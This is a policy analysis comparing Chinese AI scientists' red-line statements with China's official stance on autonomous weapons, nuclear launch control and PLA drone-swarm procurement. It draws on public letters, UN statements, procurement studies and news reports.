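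In September 2026, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis, for example if a software fault made one country's forces appear to be preparing for an attack. But extending the Lima statement to the systems that inform a leader's decision or carry it out would require the governments to agree on new wording. The simplest addition would be a promise that no launch order may be based on a warning that only AI has assessed.

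### Closer agreement than on conventional weapons?

Zeng Yi, a signatory of the Beijing red lines, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that humans should keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden in 2024. There is no sign that Zeng's briefing caused this, and American officials had also been pressing China on the subject.

The scientists' joint statements offer less to compare with the state's position. None of the five Beijing red lines deals with launch decisions. The one against AI systems gaining undue power might cover a machine that could start a nuclear war, but the signatories did not say so. The 2026 London statement addresses biology and cyberattacks. It is therefore safer to say that the state agrees with a prominent Chinese scientist than with Chinese scientists as a group.

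Chinese scientists and the government agree more closely on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones, where some scientists want stricter limits than the government does. China's conditions for acceptable autonomous weapons allow a machine to attack without a person approving each strike, as long as someone can suspend it. For nuclear weapons, China accepts that a human must control the decision to use them.

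The agreement also requires little sacrifice. An army may gain an advantage from a drone that picks its own targets after the enemy jams its link, but few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. Accepting limits on AI in early warning and targeting would be a harder test for China, which has so far avoided them by declining to endorse the Seoul Blueprint and abstaining at the UN.

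## What Chinese scientists say about autonomous weapons

The scientists' joint statements contain no red line on autonomous weapons. IDAIS participants did not mention these weapons in the statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London, and there is nothing about them in the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. A few Chinese scientists and company founders have taken a position elsewhere, mostly by signing letters that foreign researchers organised. Where those letters include specific limits, the limits are stricter than those in China's proposed ban.

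### Five meetings, no red line

The Beijing signatories could still add a red line on autonomous weapons. According to IDAIS, they called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to "build on this list" at future dialogues. IDAIS has met three times since, each time on other subjects. The London text published by Tsinghua University includes a warning about "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems", but this refers to AI that escapes its developers' control, not weapons that an army deliberately deploys.

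The phrase "human control" can mislead in the same way. According to CHAI, the scientists at the first meeting wanted "sufficient human control" over the most advanced AI systems so that the systems would not act against their makers' wishes. Diplomats in Geneva use similar words for an officer's control over an attack. If a drone that picks its own targets does what its makers intended, it raises the diplomats' concern but not the scientists'.

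One of the Beijing red lines says that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and it does not exempt governments. Read literally, it rules out an AI system that hacks into a power grid and shuts it down by itself, but not a drone that chooses a power station by itself and bombs it. Both attacks could do the same amount of harm, so the signatories were probably writing about general-purpose AI models, which can write attack code, and not about equipment that armies order for themselves.

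### Letters from 2015 to 2018

AI researchers announced the best-known letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, hosts the letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". An early count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) gave 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers, and the total later passed 34,000. These totals do not separate Chinese signatories from foreign ones, so they are weak evidence of opinion in China.

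The 2015 proposal is much wider than China's. It covers any offensive weapon beyond meaningful human control, whereas China's covers only weapons that have five traits together. The word "offensive" would probably exempt a warship's automatic missile defence, which addresses one of the usual objections to a broad ban. But the word is also hard to apply, because an army can use the same drone to attack a town or defend one.

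In August 2017, more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the CCW's parties. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists two founders under China, James Chow of UBTECH Robotics and Robert Li of Sankobot, and nine under India. Chow and Li signed as founders and chief executives, not as academic scientists. The letter was also published in Chinese, so language alone probably doesn't explain why so few founders from China signed, but the organisers may have had fewer contacts there.

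The founders warned that these weapons could become a third revolution in warfare and that terrorists or hackers might use them. They asked governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all", but they did not ask for a ban or say which weapons worried them most. A founder who accepted China's five-trait test could consistently have signed the letter. Chow's and Li's signatures are therefore evidence of concern, but not of support for any particular rule.

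The clearest position a Chinese scientist took in these letters came in March 2018. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and the press had reported that the centre would help to develop autonomous arms. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), more than 50 AI researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". He quickly did so, and they called off the boycott.

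Zhou Zhi-Hua of Nanjing University is the only signatory listed under China, though two others worked at universities in Hong Kong. By signing, Zhou went beyond his government's position in two ways. He used "meaningful human control" as the standard, a phrase China had dismissed as vague in 2016. He also opposed developing the weapons, whereas the ban China announced a month later covered only their use. But he was criticising a foreign university, so his signature doesn't show whether he would have joined a boycott of a Chinese one.

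None of the 13 Chinese signatories of the Beijing red lines, which include one on weapons of mass destruction, is among the Chinese signatories of the 2017 letter or the KAIST letter.

### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

Of the Beijing signatories, Zeng Yi has spoken most directly about military AI. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that humans must keep sufficient, effective and responsible control over all AI-enabled weapon systems. He also told the council that humans should make the final decision on nuclear weapons. MIRI quotes his statement in the same briefing that AI could cause human extinction "in the short-term and the long-term".

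Zeng's principle applies to every weapon that uses AI, while China's ban covers only those with five extreme traits. The principle is much closer to the conditions China sets for acceptable weapons. In its 2025 white paper, China said that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. The main difference from Zeng's wording is the word "relevant", which lets a government decide which systems count. Neither principle specifies how much control is enough. For example, a loitering munition that attacks unless its operator stops it within ten seconds might pass or fail Zeng's standard, depending on whether ten seconds is "sufficient".

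At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also used language broader than the five-trait test. He asked the international community to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur" and to make sure people could "press the stop button at critical moments". Taken literally, the first phrase would rule out some weapons that China's 2022 working paper accepts, including a munition that kills soldiers without anyone approving the strike. A sentence in a general speech is weaker evidence of policy than a detailed working paper, and China has not changed its test since. Still, the speech shows that Zeng could call for human control of weapons without contradicting what China's ambassador said at the meeting.

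In March 2026, Zeng signed a sharper criticism, a declaration from The Elders that faulted armed forces for putting commercial AI into weapons too early. Most of his own work on red lines has a different focus. Zeng, Guan and colleagues wrote a paper on red lines that would prevent advanced AI from threatening humanity's existence by constraining both the systems and the people behind them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

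Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with strong enforcement. They mention dangers including engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and threats to international security, but do not say what the red lines should be.

At least four of the 13 Chinese signatories of the Beijing statement support the global call for AI red lines. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the campaign's French page from CeSIA and The Future Society, lists the scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. Several Chinese organisations have also signed, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI uses abroad. Zhipu's founder signed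 the Beijing red lines as an individual, so the company's signature goes further, though it doesn't commit the company to anything specific.

The campaign's organisers do include autonomous weapons in a list of possible red lines. They suggest prohibiting the deployment and use of weapons that kill a human "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The list also includes help with weapons of mass destruction, in words close to the Beijing statement's, and AI control over nuclear launches.

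The organisers warn that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views and that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing specific red lines. They also updated the page in 2026, after many people had signed, so the example shouldn't be treated as the signatories' position. The organisers note that the United States and China have agreed on the principle behind the nuclear launch example, and they cite a consensus of Chinese and American scientists for the example on AI that copies itself. They cite no such agreement for autonomous weapons.

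If states adopted the example as a rule, it would still go further than China's ban. It would probably outlaw the learning drones with an off switch, which China's test would not ban, because a switch that nobody uses is hardly meaningful control. However, a government could read "and" to mean that the ban applies only when both control and accountability are missing, and then avoid the ban by naming an officer as accountable for every drone it releases. The example also covers deployment and use but leaves out development, as did China's 2018 proposal, which covered only use.

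The organisers report that autonomous weapons came up at each of the six workshops they held in the half-year after the launch, alongside loss of control and AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. They present this as a sign of possible agreement on what is unacceptable. They name Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participating governments, but not China, so the workshops are poor evidence of Chinese opinion.

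### Policy experts and military researchers

Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing red lines, is a former vice foreign minister, not a scientist. She and John Allen, a retired American general, led the dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution on AI in national security. Participants discussed topics including which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how people should oversee the weapons' use.

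Unlike China's test, which depends on how a weapon works, a list of forbidden targets depends on what the weapon attacks. If states put dams on the list, an army could not send an autonomous drone against a dam even if an operator could call the drone back at any time. The list would not stop the army from using a much less controllable drone against other targets. It could therefore add to China's proposal without widening the proposal's definition of an unacceptable weapon, which may make it easier for a former Chinese official to discuss. The list would add least for targets that humanitarian law already protects, such as hospitals.

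More recent work from the same circle, such as the Tsinghua centre's March 2026 essays, has shifted its focus towards misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. According to MIRI, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argued in April 2025 for Chinese-American cooperation on "the existential risks of AI". These Chinese policy experts are writing about dangers that both governments share and can discuss without having to defend their own weapons.

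Military researchers are a separate group, and none of the Chinese signatories discussed here signed as a member of the armed forces. The 2011 military dictionary that Kania found defines AI weapons but does not say which ones an army should give up, so it doesn't show what military scholars think of a ban.

### Further than the state, or around it?

| Text or forum | Chinese participants | What they supported or discussed | Compared with China's proposed ban |
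|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the CCW, 2017 | Two company founders | Protection from autonomous weapons | Too general to compare |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | One scientist | No development without meaningful human control | Goes further |
| Security Council briefing, 2023 | One scientist | Human control of all AI-enabled weapons | Goes further, but close to China's general principle |
| Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue | Former official and policy experts | Forbidden targets and human oversight | Restricts targets, not types of weapon |
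| Global Call, 2025 | Three scientists and a policy scholar, among others | Red lines that governments would define | Leaves the question open |
| IDAIS statements, 2023–2026 | Scientists, company heads and policy experts | Red lines on other subjects | Avoids the subject |

None of the signatories or speakers in the table adopted the five-trait test in these texts. Zeng comes closest to repeating an official position, though it is the general demand for human control rather than the narrow ban. Zhou is the only one whose signature clearly conflicts with the official distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Under that distinction, a weapon can be acceptable without a person approving each attack, and even a weapon that China calls unacceptable might be lawful to build.

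Two scientists are too few to represent their profession, but their statements show that a Chinese scientist could publicly support stricter limits than the government's, at least in a 2018 letter about South Korea and a 2023 UN briefing.

### What silence can show

The scientists who have said nothing may agree with the government. Some may think the five-trait test is adequate, or that China needs autonomous weapons as long as the United States is building them. Both positions are reasonable for a Chinese citizen, and a scientist who held either would have little reason to sign a letter. But silence alone is not evidence of support, because a scientist can also stay silent out of disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

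The agenda of the meetings explains at least part of the omission. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had all objected to autonomous weapons by signing the 2017 letter and the KAIST letter, yet they later signed the Beijing statement, whose red lines left those weapons out. Their Chinese co-signatories may also have objected to autonomous weapons and still signed.

The Venice participants came close to explaining this choice. They asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition", according to IDAIS. Autonomous weapons are central to that competition. If the participants had tried to restrict them, they would have had to discuss American and Chinese forces, and might have lost the goodwill they needed for their other proposals.

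Speaking about the army may also be risky for Chinese scientists. All the letters in this section were about a foreign university or governments in general, and none of the Chinese signatories used them to criticise a Chinese weapons programme. American researchers have been more direct. According to the Global Call's organisers, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in early 2026 urging their own firms to uphold limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

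Leading Chinese scientists have more to lose than most by publicly criticizing autonomous weapons. Yao, Xue and Zeng help run the China AI Safety and Development Association, which advises the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association faced "substantial domestic challenges" even without confronting the armed forces. Scientists in that position might reasonably decide that a public complaint about drones would achieve nothing and would lose them the access they need to argue for safer AI models.

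The signature lists don't show which explanation is right. Of the 25 people who signed the Beijing statement, only Bengio, Hinton and Russell had signed the 2017 letter or the KAIST letter. All three are foreign, but the other nine foreign signatories had signed neither letter. If three of the 25 were picked at random, all three would be foreign about one time in ten. The pattern is too weak to show that Chinese signatories were holding back, especially as Bengio, Hinton and Russell are among the first people any campaigner would approach.

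It is also hard to tell whether organisers left a subject off the agenda out of caution or simply chose other topics. Organisers who want Chinese scientists and officials to attend have a reason to leave the Chinese military off the programme, so that nobody at the meeting has to refuse to discuss it. Drafts or minutes from the Beijing meeting could show whether anyone proposed a red line on autonomous weapons and who objected, but the organisers have published only the final statement and a short account of the meeting.

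## Explanations for the difference between the two positions

Chinese scientists have asked for a ban on AI systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, and Chinese regulators have at least told developers to guard against such help. The government would ban only those autonomous weapons that combine five extreme traits, and most of the scientists have not commented on autonomous weapons. China might be more willing to restrict the first use of AI than the second for several reasons. An official could believe all of them, but they would lead to different behaviour, so China's record can be evidence for or against each.

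### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that a ban on AI uplift would mainly restrain companies and their customers, while a broad ban on autonomous weapons would restrain the PLA directly. China has already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so an uplift ban would add few restrictions on its armed forces, except on help with nuclear warheads, which no official Chinese text on AI restricts. Mako comes close to this explanation in his article for the Lieber Institute, where he writes that the five-trait threshold leaves out many emerging capabilities, including some that China is developing. The same reasoning applies beyond China, since most governments find it easier to regulate businesses than their own armies. If it is right, the PLA should be working on weapons that a broader ban would cover, and other military powers should behave in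 much the same way.

Other analysts, including Kania and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, think China's position is deliberately vague. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, surveyed official, military and academic sources from China and identified a "strategic use of ambiguity" that balances international cooperation with national security. On this account, China gains credit with the many governments that want a treaty without being bound by one, because it can rely on other states to block it. If so, China is likely to keep its conditions vague even when circumstances change, and to avoid being the state that visibly stops a treaty.

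Chinese officials talk about balancing humanitarian concerns against military security. Their best argument is that a ban would be very hard to verify. A drone that needs permission to attack today might need only a software update to attack without it, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. A country that kept the ban could therefore lose a war to one that cheated. Qi (2026), writing from Peking University, says in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that China and the United States both see AI as a key factor in the future military balance. A government that fears losing to a rival that cheats would probably be more willing to accept limits that also bind its rivals, and would want ways to verify them.

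The difference may also have arisen without anyone in Beijing choosing it, because separate institutions handle each issue. The internet regulator and the standards committee deal with chatbots, the Foreign Ministry deals with arms treaties, and the Central Military Commission runs the armed forces. Scientists who advise on AI safety may meet only the regulator and the committee. If this explanation is right, the scientists' ideas should appear in civilian rules but not in military ones, and the scientists should have few military contacts.

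### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese originals.

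They found the PLA experimenting with AI for targeting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests were for help with the first three steps, and a few were for help assessing damage. The PLA was therefore openly seeking software to locate targets much more than software to decide whether to attack them.

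That distinction matters less once the software is inside a weapon. Some requests were for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and others were for better target-homing for torpedoes. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for ways to recognise camouflaged personnel. A commander could use that tool to warn troops about an ambush, but a weapon would also need it to find and attack people. The Red Cross wants states to ban weapons that do this, while China's test would allow them.

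The study covers only unclassified requests, and Probasco and colleagues largely set aside those for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to analyse separately. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the projects were small and short, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

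An October 2025 Reuters investigation, published in The Jerusalem Post, deals more directly with weapons. Reporters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. About two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University had filed a patent on using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting small drones and light aircraft. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed, and a patent doesn't prove that a working weapon exists.

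### Swarms on state television

On 20 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone-swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology (Asia Society, *PLA Watch 14*, 2026). The military said one soldier could handle more than 200 drones (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026). According to DroneXL (2026), each drone can switch between scouting, acting as a decoy and striking, and the drones divide these roles among themselves. A researcher at the university said the drones could also plan their own routes when an enemy jams them.

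The state-owned company CETC claims to have a drone swarm system in which each truck launches 48 drones and a command vehicle manages 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes the company's engineers as claiming that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". The institute also found a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai, advertising a quadcopter module with "autonomous target recognition".

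These claims are awkward for China's diplomats because drones that continue a mission without a signal can't receive an order to stop. This hardly matters if the mission is to take photographs, but if it includes a strike on specific targets, the drones fit neither of China's two classes of weapon, like the jammed loitering munition.

Supervising many drones is difficult even with a perfect communications link. An operator who divided ten minutes equally among 200 drones would have three seconds for each. In practice, the operator would have to give orders to the group and leave each drone's choices to software.

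| System | Public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| University swarm of more than 200 drones | Test shown on state television, 2026 | The PLA has tested a swarm; its behaviour under jamming rests on the developers' word |
| CETC swarm of 96 drones | State television video and company claims, 2026 | The company has launchers and drones to show; "zero signal" is a claim |
| Norinco P60 combat-support vehicle | Unveiled in February 2025 | The maker says it drives itself at 50 km/h, not that it chooses targets |
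| Recognition module for quadcopters | Company advertisement | Someone wants to sell it |
| Drones that recognise and track targets | About two dozen tenders and patents | Military demand and research |
| Control of more than 80 airborne assets | One request for bids | Military demand |

The PLA also displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at the Beijing parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade showed that these vehicles exist, but not how they would select targets.

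None of this shows that China has deployed a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself. Experts said in November 2026 that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use anywhere, according to IBTimes UK. But activists told the Los Angeles Times that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones. The two groups may disagree partly because they define "fully autonomous" differently.

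Even so, the Chinese programmes fit the explanation based on who would have to obey a ban. The PLA is investing in swarms and target recognition, which the narrow ban China supports would allow but a broader one might prohibit. The programmes fit the fear of rivals equally well, because a government that expected its enemies to build such weapons would also want its own.

### What the military writes about human control

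The PLA's newspaper, the PLA Daily, has repeatedly published articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI, or the responsibility for it. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) used combinations of keywords to count such articles among more than 145,000 that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

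The rise is less striking than it looks, because the paper was also publishing much more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share of those articles that asserted the commander's authority grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as fast as the assertions. The paper has mostly repeated an old message more often. Lim's more important finding is that the paper has kept the message as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

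The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its articles are good evidence of what the military is willing to say officially but not of what officers believe, as Lim himself notes. He also finds that the articles allow for commanders giving machines limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. China's diplomats ask for much the same thing in Geneva. The military's public position therefore gives no sign that the Foreign Ministry is promising a kind of human control that the military rejects.

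Analysts disagree about the purpose of this control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson identify the primacy of "Party-led human control" as a defining principle of the Chinese debate. In Lim's articles, however, arguments about commanders and battlefields outnumber arguments about party control by more than 20 to 1. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because in the PLA an argument in professional language can also serve a political purpose. Either purpose, military or political, gives the leadership a reason to dislike a weapon that nobody can stop, whether or not there is a treaty.

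Other writing points towards more autonomy. The Stanley Center (2020), an American policy institute, published a paper that predicted "flash wars", in which fighting between autonomous systems "might be the only way out". *The China AI and Autonomy Report* describes a Chinese article on commanding autonomous weapons that treats keeping a human in the loop as an intermediate stage. In March 2026 the PLA Daily itself ran an article on winning by quantity in swarm operations, where a commander can give less attention to each drone as their number grows. McCauley analysed the article for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*.

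Chinese defence experts also worry about military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and reports misgivings about systems that commanders can't trust. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* summarises a review of more than 50 academic articles, in which many experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation. The two reviews may include some of the same articles, so they may not be independent samples.

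Politics could still push the PLA towards relying on machines. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that Chinese leaders may want AI decision aids to make up for an officer corps they consider weak. In January 2026, the Defence Ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which left only Xi and one other member on the Central Military Commission. Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both reflect Xi's distrust of his commanders, but he finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with software. This political motive also applies more to AI that advises headquarters than to weapons that attack by themselves.

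### Are civilian and military AI separate in China?

China has separate rules for civilian and military AI, but the companies and the technology are much less separate. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It focused on the 338 organisations, out of 1,560 winners, that had won at least twice. State-owned companies and defence-linked institutes made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners, but newer firms from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups. Some research institutions without well-documented defence links also supplied products with clear military uses.

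Developers can comply with the scientists' demands on biology without slowing the PLA's work on drones, even if the same companies work in both fields. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models. A developer that followed the standards committee's advice to filter weapons knowledge out of its training data would therefore be removing that knowledge from a model the PLA might use. This would hinder the military very little, because a model doesn't need to know about pathogens to help a drone find a tank.

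The institutional explanation must therefore rest on separate officials and forums rather than separate technology, and the evidence for this is better. The scientists who signed in Beijing have known links to the State Council and to bodies that advise on AI, while none is listed as holding a military post. At least one signatory, Fu Ying, is a partial exception, because her talks with American experts covered military AI and gave her a channel for raising the subject.

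### Did the scientists influence the government?

Influence is hard to prove, because scientists and officials can reach the same view by reading the same research. Contact between them is some evidence, but stronger evidence would be an official text that copied an unusual phrase from the scientists, a decision that reversed an earlier policy after scientists objected, or a drafter who said where an idea came from.

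The scientists did have contact with senior officials at the Beijing meeting, where the officials reportedly greeted the red lines with enthusiasm. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names one of the company heads who attended, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.ai, but none of the officials. It would help to know which ministries they came from, because enthusiasm would be easy to explain from the science ministry but surprising from the Central Military Commission.

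The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework overlaps with four of the five red lines but does not use their wording. Of the four, the weapons item is the weakest evidence that the scientists influenced the framework, because so many people were already worried about AI and biological weapons. The inclusion of AI that copies itself is stronger evidence, because this was probably a less common concern for a government committee. The scientists may therefore have influenced officials' thinking about losing control of AI more than their thinking about weapons. In its 2025 white paper, the government praised the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines but did not mention the red lines.

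The official position may also have influenced the scientists, since they moved closer to the official texts in London by narrowing their concern to non-state actors. They may have learnt what Chinese officials would tolerate, or thought that American officials would be just as unwilling to discuss state programmes. Drafts of the London declaration might show which explanation is correct.

The scientists have had no visible influence on China's position on autonomous weapons. China published its five traits in 2018, five years before the dialogues began, and has hardly changed them since. The institutional explanation predicts this, but the lack of change isn't strong support for it. The scientists never jointly asked for a change, so nobody knows how officials would have reacted to such a request.

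### How different are the United States and Russia?

Much of the pattern also appears outside China. The heads of leading American AI companies want laws against using AI to create biological weapons, while the American government rejects binding rules on autonomous weapons. Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) notes that major militaries in general resist serious constraints on what they develop.

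American forces are also further along in at least one respect, the use of AI in combat. The United States and Israel have used AI-based targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying Guardian reporting. People may still approve the strikes, so these systems are not necessarily autonomous weapons, but the Chinese evidence consists of tests, displays and tenders. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). A Chinese general could cite these developments to argue for more spending on swarms.

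China differs mainly in its diplomacy. It abstained on the recent UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations at that year's review conference. It counted China among 40 countries in favour of new law, but with the note "on use only", which was much less than most of the others were asking for.

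Something similar may have happened in November 2026. Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the states that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol at the review conference, and reports diplomats' complaints that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates looked for a compromise. If the account is right, China was more favourable to a treaty than Russia or the United States. But the account is imprecise. It counts European states in general among the supporters, then names France and Germany as opponents of binding law, whereas IBTimes UK lists both among the countries demanding a timetable for binding rules.

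Ambiguity would explain why China abstains instead of voting no, and why it criticises others so freely. In March 2026, two months after the broadcast about the 200-drone swarm, China's defence spokesman warned that American military AI could bring about the dystopia of *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026). Similarly, CNAS (2018) reported that on the day China announced its support for a ban in 2018, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. These actions don't strictly contradict China's statements, since the 2018 ban would have covered only use and the spokesman was objecting to unrestricted use, but they show how much China can develop without breaking its own stated rules.

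An abstention can also be sincere. A government that wants a narrow treaty has a good reason to abstain when most states are asking for a wider one. The United States and Russia don't want either kind of treaty, so voting against reflects their position. The votes fit this explanation as well as they fit calculated ambiguity.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The best test so far of fear of rivals as an explanation came on 19 November 2026, when Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI, for which he used the administration's term "SI" (super intelligence), should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

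The Chinese version of Xi and Trump's understanding is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That sentence doesn't mention weapons and could equally apply to civilian AI, such as a chatbot. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

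An attack on an aircraft carrier would surely count as "major", but a single drone strike on a truck probably wouldn't, and most autonomous weapons are for smaller attacks. Both armies could therefore keep every programme described here and still honour the understanding as Bessent described it. Xi's willingness to agree with his main rival is what one would expect if fear of rivals explains China's position, but also if the promise required him to give up nothing.

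Two older facts count against fear of cheating as the main explanation. China declined both the American declaration on military AI and the Seoul text, although the United States had endorsed them. China also hasn't asked for inspections of autonomous weapons, though it wants a verification mechanism for the ban on biological weapons. A government worried mainly about cheating should want verification in both cases. China could reasonably reply that software is impossible to inspect, or that inspectors would learn too much about its own weapons. The second reply would mean that China is refusing a stricter ban partly because of what compliance would reveal about the PLA.

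### Which explanations fit best

The evidence best supports the explanation that the positions differ because of who would have to obey each limit, although China does accept some limits on its own forces. It belongs to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, admits chemical weapons inspectors and has affirmed human control over nuclear launches. It resists limits that would take away something the PLA wants. A restriction on AI help with developing weapons of mass destruction would take away very little, while a broad ban on autonomous weapons might take away drone swarms. The United States has made a similar choice despite its very different political system, which supports this reading.

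A desire to keep its weapons doesn't explain China's habit of supporting a treaty in principle. Ambiguity does explain it, and both explanations can be true, since a government that wants to keep its weapons can also want credit for restraint. The evidence shows that the ambiguity exists and is useful to China, but it is still unknown whether officials planned it.

The institutional explanation works best for the scientists' position. It accounts for why meetings about chatbots don't cover drones, and why regulators and arms control officials rarely refer to each other's work. It doesn't account for why the government's own ban is so narrow, because the diplomats who wrote it were working on autonomous weapons and knew what a wider ban would mean.

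The public record does not show how far the PLA is motivated by a wish to keep its options open and how far by fear of what others will build, because both motives lead to the same tenders and the same narrow ban. They would lead to different responses only if the United States offered a verifiable agreement for both countries to give up a useful class of autonomous weapons, which it has not done.
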